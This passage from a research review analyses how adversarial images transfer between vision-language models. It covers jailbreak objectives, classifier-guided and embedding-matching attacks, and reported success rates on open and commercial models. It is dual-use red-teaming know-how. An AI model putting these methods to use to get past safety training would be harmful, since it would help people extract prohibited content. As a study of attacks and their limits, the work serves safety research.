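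The main experiments do not include held-out models or ensembles. The closest experiment to a transfer test used a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. Optimising for the fixed target succeeded on 2% of requests, and optimising the expected score succeeded on 23%. The latter rate rose to 50% when the search started from the unprotected model's harmful answers, though only on requests where the attack on that model had worked. The attack reused these answers as example text but searched for a new suffix.

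Extending the objective to an ensemble would also require choosing how to combine the models' expected scores. Adding the scores would favour whichever model is easiest to attack, as averaging probabilities does. Adding their logarithms would instead direct the search towards the models where the attack is failing, as the summed negative log-likelihood does.

Two text-based works suggest smaller changes. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) keeps a target but replaces it each round with one of the model's current answers, chosen by scores for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness and other criteria. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) found that attacks with a high target loss usually failed, but that a low loss did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. It proposes comparing harmful and harmless responses instead of considering only the harmful one.

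Judge-based objectives also exist for VLMs, but they do not adjust pixels. *VERA-V* (2025) and *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) train a model to write text and picture descriptions, which an image generator turns into pictures. The reward is a judge's score of the target's answer. Both methods need only the target's responses, so they can be used directly on a closed model, but they produce new pictures for each request, not one universal image.

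### Classifiers in place of the summed loss

Zhang and colleagues' Jailbreak Connectivity, the cheaper alternative to the summed loss mentioned earlier, keeps a fixed target on one VLM and replaces each additional model i with two small image classifiers. They tested it in September and October 2026. One classifier gives the probability sᵢ that the model will answer when it sees the image, and the other gives the probability hᵢ that an answer, if it comes, will be harmful. With L₀ for the ordinary loss on the first VLM, and α and β for weights between 0 and 1, the objective is

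L(x) = αL₀(x) − (1 − α) Σᵢ [β log sᵢ(x) + (1 − β) log hᵢ(x)]

When β is one half, the bracket equals half the logarithm of the predicted probability of a harmful answer, sᵢhᵢ. For the additional models, the search therefore optimises for harmful answers without requiring any particular wording.

Zhang and colleagues did not include the summed loss among their main baselines or in their ablation, so their results do not show how much better or worse the classifiers perform. Testing this looks feasible. Their three open models total about 28 billion parameters, or roughly 56 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and Schaeffer and colleagues had already summed the loss over eight VLMs.

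They did compare their method with FORCE, using Qwen3-VL as the source for both:

| Version | Source (Qwen3-VL) | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORCE | 72.5% | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| Jailbreak Connectivity | 74.6% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Without the classifier for answering | 75.9% | 39.3% | 55.6% |
| Without the classifier for harmfulness | 79.3% | 54.9% | 54.0% |
| Without the curve between two images | 28.7% | 27.7% | 35.0% |

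Removing either classifier reduced success on the two target models by 15 to 31 points and slightly increased it on the source model, so the classifiers directed the search towards the targets. But the full method was only about 4 points better than FORCE, which uses no information about the targets. Removing the curve reduced success the most, including on the source, so much of the method's strength doesn't come from how it replaces the sum.

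To make universal images, Zhang and colleagues drop the prompt and optimize the image to raise the likelihood of 100 harmful sentences, much as Qi and colleagues did. On Qwen3-VL, one such image worked for an average of 34 of 40 new requests, compared with 17 for Qi and colleagues' method. The figure for InternVL3.5 was 22 of 40.

Success rates on commercial models are far higher than those of UltraBreak or FORCE. They averaged 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep, an attack that writes the request into the picture. These tests apparently used images made for individual requests, and the comparison doesn't include a success rate without an attack.

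They also assume an attacker who has repeated access to the target model, though not to its weights or gradients. To train the classifiers, someone must send the model many images and label each response as a refusal, a harmless answer or a harmful one. An attacker who optimises an image only on surrogates doesn't need this access. The success rates on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore weak evidence of whether an image would work on a model that the attacker had never queried.

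## Objectives that match image embeddings

The losses described so far all depend on the text that a language model produces. Another family uses only the vision encoder. Researchers choose a target picture or caption, then adjust an image until its embedding resembles the target's. Such images have transferred to commercial VLMs with success rates above 90%, but success in those tests usually meant that the model described the image wrongly, not that it gave a harmful answer.

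### A loss computed in the encoder

Let E(x) be the embedding of image x, and e the embedding of the target. The usual loss, in the form given by *SGHA-Attack* (2026), is the cosine distance between them:

L(x) = 1 − cos(E(x), e),  where cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The target can be a caption because encoders such as CLIP come with a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. E(x) is usually a single vector that summarises the whole picture, whereas a VLM receives one embedding per patch.

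Suppose a photo of a teapot has the embedding (1, 0) and a photo of a lighthouse has (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, so the loss is 1. If small pixel changes move the teapot's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), the similarity rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.2, although a person would still see a teapot.

With K surrogate encoders, researchers average the losses:

L(x) = (1/K) Σₖ [1 − cos(Eₖ(x), eₖ)]

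Each encoder has its own target vector eₖ, so the encoders can use embeddings of different lengths, just as the summed likelihood loss allows for different tokenisers.

| | Likelihood of a target response | Embedding match |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient passes through** | Language model, connector and encoder | Encoder only |
| **Weights needed** | A whole VLM | A vision encoder |
| **Prompts in the loss** | One or many | None |
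| **What the researcher can specify** | Any text | What the image should resemble |

Encoders are also much smaller than language models. An encoder with 400 million parameters takes about 0.8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. 64 of them need about 51 gigabytes, less than half of what eight 7-billion-parameter language models need.

If an image x and a target picture x* produce exactly the same patch embeddings V, every VLM with that encoder must treat them identically:

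p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(V) ; emb(q)]) = p(a | x*, q)

This holds for any question, connector and language model. The adversarial image therefore transfers perfectly among these VLMs, but only in the sense that each responds as it would to the target image x*. If a model refuses a request accompanied by x*, it will also refuse the same request with the adversarial image. In practice, matches are approximate, and matching the summary vector does not guarantee that the patch embeddings match.

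### Pictures work better than captions as targets

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried both kinds of target. They paired each photo with an unrelated caption and used an image generator to turn the caption into a target picture. Their surrogates included encoders from CLIP and from BLIP, an early VLM. Making an image took less than a second.

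They then asked six VLMs what the altered photos showed. The table gives the average similarity between the answers and the target captions, as measured by five CLIP text encoders.

| Model tested | Unaltered photo | Caption as target | Picture as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
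| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

Unrelated sentences score about 0.4 on this measure, so the increases matter more than the scores. The increases were large for BLIP and UniDiffuser and negligible for Img2Prompt and LLaVA. BLIP was also one of the surrogates, so its increase may not reflect transfer. The caption-target scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical on all five text encoders, which suggests a copying error.

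Caption targets transferred less well to every model than generated pictures did, even though they produced a much closer match on the surrogate. On one CLIP encoder, the generated pictures had a similarity of 0.31 to their captions. Images fitted to those pictures had a similarity of 0.30 to the captions, while images fitted directly to the captions reached 0.57, far above a genuine picture of the same subject. Zhao and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains the weaker transfer.

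In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) found an even larger gap when they used embedding matching for jailbreaks. They split each harmful request into a vague written question and a picture of the prohibited subject, then replaced the picture with a harmless-looking image made to match its CLIP embedding. Three volunteers judged the answers. On LLaVA, the attack succeeded 85% to 87% of the time with picture targets and less than 1% of the time with caption targets.

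They attribute the difference to a gap between the regions where CLIP places pictures and captions. Suppose the first number of an embedding is 1 for every picture and −1 for every caption, and the second number represents the subject. A picture of a lighthouse is (1, 1) and its caption is (−1, 1). An image whose embedding matches the caption's exactly has a first number of −1, which the language model has never received from a real picture.

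This attack produced harmful answers, but LLaVA uses the same frozen CLIP encoder, so the researchers had gradients through part of the target model. The image supplied the subject of the request in a form that safety training on text had not covered, whereas a universal jailbreak would make the model generally willing to comply. Success was lower on LLaMA-Adapter V2, at 60% to 63%, which Shayegani and colleagues link to that model's weaker understanding of images.

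### Both losses against Bard

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested both an embedding loss and a likelihood loss on Bard. The embedding attack moved each photo's embedding as far as possible from its original value on three encoders. The likelihood attack raised the probability of a target sentence, summed over three VLMs. Both used the same search method and the same limit on pixel changes.

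Bard described the main object wrongly for 22 of 100 photos with the embedding attack, 10 with the likelihood attack, and none when the photos were unaltered. Dong and colleagues suggest that vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, especially since commercial language models are much larger than the open ones they used.

This explanation is plausible, but the attacks also differed in other ways. Any wrong object counted as a success, which was close to what the embedding attack optimised for. The likelihood attack optimised for one particular sentence. The attacks also used different surrogates. The embedding attack used encoders from CLIP, BLIP-2 and a standard image classifier, while the likelihood attack used BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the last two of which have the same encoder.

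The variety of encoders may matter. In a smaller test of the embedding attack on 20 photos, attacking a single encoder fooled Bard on at most one photo, attacking a pair fooled it on two or three, and attacking all three fooled it on four. A fairer comparison would use the encoders of the same three VLMs for the embedding loss and give both attacks the same target.

The embedding attack's photos also misled GPT-4V 45% of the time, Bing Chat 26% and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot 86%, compared with 0% to 4% for unaltered photos. GPT-4V's rate was partly due to vague descriptions. Chen and colleagues counted each type of failure separately in their own test on Bard. With the same limit on pixel changes, their common-weakness method caused misdescription in 12% of cases, failure to recognise anything (which they call blindness) in 27%, and refusal in 4%. A single success rate that counts all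 "wrong" answers can therefore consist largely of blindness.

### Adding more encoders

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested how transfer changes with up to 64 surrogates. (They are a different group from Liu and colleagues of 2016.) They began with image classifiers and minimised the average cross-entropy of a chosen label. This is the likelihood loss again, with a label in place of a target response. On held-out classifiers, the success rate with T surrogates followed

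success rate = α log T + C

so each doubling of the ensemble added about the same number of percentage points.

Three open VLMs described the same images, and GPT-4 judged whether the descriptions mentioned the chosen object. Badly distorted images counted as failures. Success again grew with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, though much faster on some VLMs than on others. Small ensembles had little effect.

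Liu and colleagues also derived a theoretical rate. When the number of independently drawn models, T, is very large, the average loss on the population exceeds its minimum by about D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 pixel values, so the formula gives an excess of 1,176 for 64 models, which is far too high to explain the observed transfer. Liu and colleagues treat the theory as a sign that the attacks converge, not as a prediction, because their models were not independent draws.

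With many surrogates, the models' gradients increasingly cancelled out, and ordinary search methods stopped making progress. Liu and colleagues avoided this with the common-weakness method. Using CLIP encoders as surrogates, they report success rates above 90% on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and above 80% on other commercial VLMs. Summing a likelihood loss over dozens of VLMs might cause the same problem with cancelling gradients.

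Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single perturbation that disrupts the embedding of any image, as in older work on classifiers. They used pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders, but optimised against only a quarter of the pool at each step, favouring encoders that the perturbation had not yet fooled. The attack succeeded more often with larger pools, including against VLMs that captioned images and answered questions about them.

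The method still worked with one encoder per step, so a larger pool need not mean more computation per step. Huang and colleagues found that the rule for choosing encoders was not the main reason the method succeeded. Researchers could use the same sampling to test likelihood losses on far more than eight VLMs, if they could store that many and load a few at a time.

### High success rates on commercial models

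Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, averaged the cosine loss over three CLIP encoders. At each step, they compared a random part of the altered photo with the target picture. To evaluate the attack, they had the same commercial model describe both pictures and counted a similarity score above 0.3 between the descriptions as a success. They also checked how many of the target's hand-labelled keywords appeared in the altered photo's description.

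| Model tested | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

The 95% figure therefore means that GPT-4o's descriptions usually had something in common with the target, not that they were usually complete. The similarity is unlikely to be accidental, since Zhao and colleagues' method scored only 2% on GPT-4o in the same test. Among newer models, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4.5 and 37% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning models were about as vulnerable as the others, perhaps because they reason only in text and use the same vision components.

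Comparing whole pictures instead of random parts gave the closest match on the surrogates but the worst transfer. So an embedding loss can be a poor guide to success on other models, as the likelihood loss is. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

Tighter limits on the pixel changes reduced transfer sharply. When each pixel value could change by up to 16 on a 0–255 scale, the success rate on GPT-4o was 95%. It fell to 82% with a limit of 8 and 26% with a limit of 4. This is only modest evidence against the freedom explanation, because tighter limits also weaken the attack on the surrogates.

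Embedding losses remained a standard way to make attacks transfer between models through 2026. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) studies better starting points for the search, but still defines transfer attacks by similarity to a target across several surrogate encoders. *VCP-Attack* adds a term that moves the embedding away from the original subject, and was tested on seven open and three commercial VLMs. *SGHA-Attack* replaces the single target image with a weighted mixture of several images. It reports that transfer is less reliable when the attacked model's encoder, connector or image processing differs from the surrogate's.

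### Describing an image wrongly and complying with a request

These results are consistent with the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported, because the attacks had different goals. For example, a photo of a teapot might be altered to match the embedding of a bowl of lentil soup, then shown to a VLM trained to refuse requests for recipes. If the model describes the photo as a bowl of soup, Li and colleagues would count the attack as a success. But if someone asks for the recipe, the model can still refuse, as it would with a real photo of soup, and Schaeffer and colleagues would count that as a failure.

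The effect may not extend to every question about the image. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes images optimised to change the apparent main object. LLaVA's general descriptions of these images were completely wrong, but it still answered most questions about other aspects correctly. Dong and colleagues found that their successful images still worked on Bard when they reworded the prompt, but every version asked for a description.

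The earlier conjecture that VLMs agree only on images like those in their training would also explain why wrong descriptions transfer better. An image whose embedding matches an ordinary picture's can benefit from this agreement, while one optimised only to produce a compliant answer may not. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Separating the loss, the outcome and the encoder

The likelihood loss alone does not prevent transfer. Liu and colleagues used it on classifiers, and the resulting images made VLMs give wrong descriptions. The loss also had some success against Bard. The outcome the attacker wants seems to matter more. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes images optimised on MiniGPT-4 to give its answers a chosen sentiment, a milder goal than a jailbreak. On other VLMs, the average success rates were 39% for positive, 33% for negative and 80% for neutral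 answers. These figures overstate the effect, since GPT-4o's answers to unaltered images already had those sentiments 28%, 5% and 67% of the time. Transfer to GPT-4o was the weakest.

Similar encoders also help transfer, at least when the attack targets embeddings. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), images made on one CLIP model disrupted the matching of pictures and captions about 84% of the time on another CLIP model with a different architecture. On ALBEF, a separately developed model, the rates were 32% when the task was to find the caption and 50% when it was to find the picture. Outsiders usually don't know which encoder a commercial VLM uses, so high transfer rates to these models cannot show how much similarity was necessary.

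The existing results leave important combinations untested:

| Loss | Outcome sought | Encoder of the tested model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Compliance | Same or different | Schaeffer and colleagues: no transfer except between close relatives |
| Likelihood | Wrong description | Unknown | Dong and colleagues: 10% on Bard |
| Embedding | Wrong description | Unknown | Li and colleagues: 29% to 95% on three commercial models |
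| Embedding | Compliance | Same | Shayegani and colleagues: 85% to 87% on LLaVA |

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) comes close to the comparison needed. It tests embedding attacks and attacks on whole VLMs against models that do and do not share the surrogate's encoder, but the embedding attacks use CLIP as the surrogate and the others use BLIP-2, so the loss and the encoder change together. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) separates components more cleanly. It attacks systems that retrieve a document image and then answer questions about it, and it distinguishes cases where one of the two surrogate components matches the target system from cases where neither does.

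Researchers could apply the same idea to the Prismatic VLMs, which combine the same language models with different encoders. They would take one VLM as the surrogate and make four sets of images, using the whole model for the likelihood loss and only its encoder for the embedding loss. To keep the test harmless, they could first train all the models to refuse recipes.

| | Wrong description | Compliance |
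|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood loss** | Target response: "The picture shows a lighthouse" | Target response: a recipe for lentil soup |
| **Embedding loss** | Target picture: a lighthouse | Target picture: one that leads the surrogate to give a recipe |

The experiments would start every search from the same photos, with the same limit on pixel changes, and test the resulting images on held-out models, some with the same encoder and some with different ones. If images made with both losses transferred when the target was a wrong description but not when it was compliance, the choice of target would be the main obstacle to transfer. If only images made with the embedding loss transferred for wrong descriptions, the choice of loss would matter. If images transferred only to models with the same encoder, the earlier successes probably depended on similar encoders.

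The researchers might be unable to fill the last cell, because an embedding loss needs a target and there may be no ordinary picture that leads a well-trained model to give a recipe it would otherwise refuse. They could use the embedding of an image already optimised with the likelihood loss, but that image may work only because of peculiarities of the surrogate. If so, matching its embedding more closely would reproduce those peculiarities, and the new image would be no more likely to transfer than the original.
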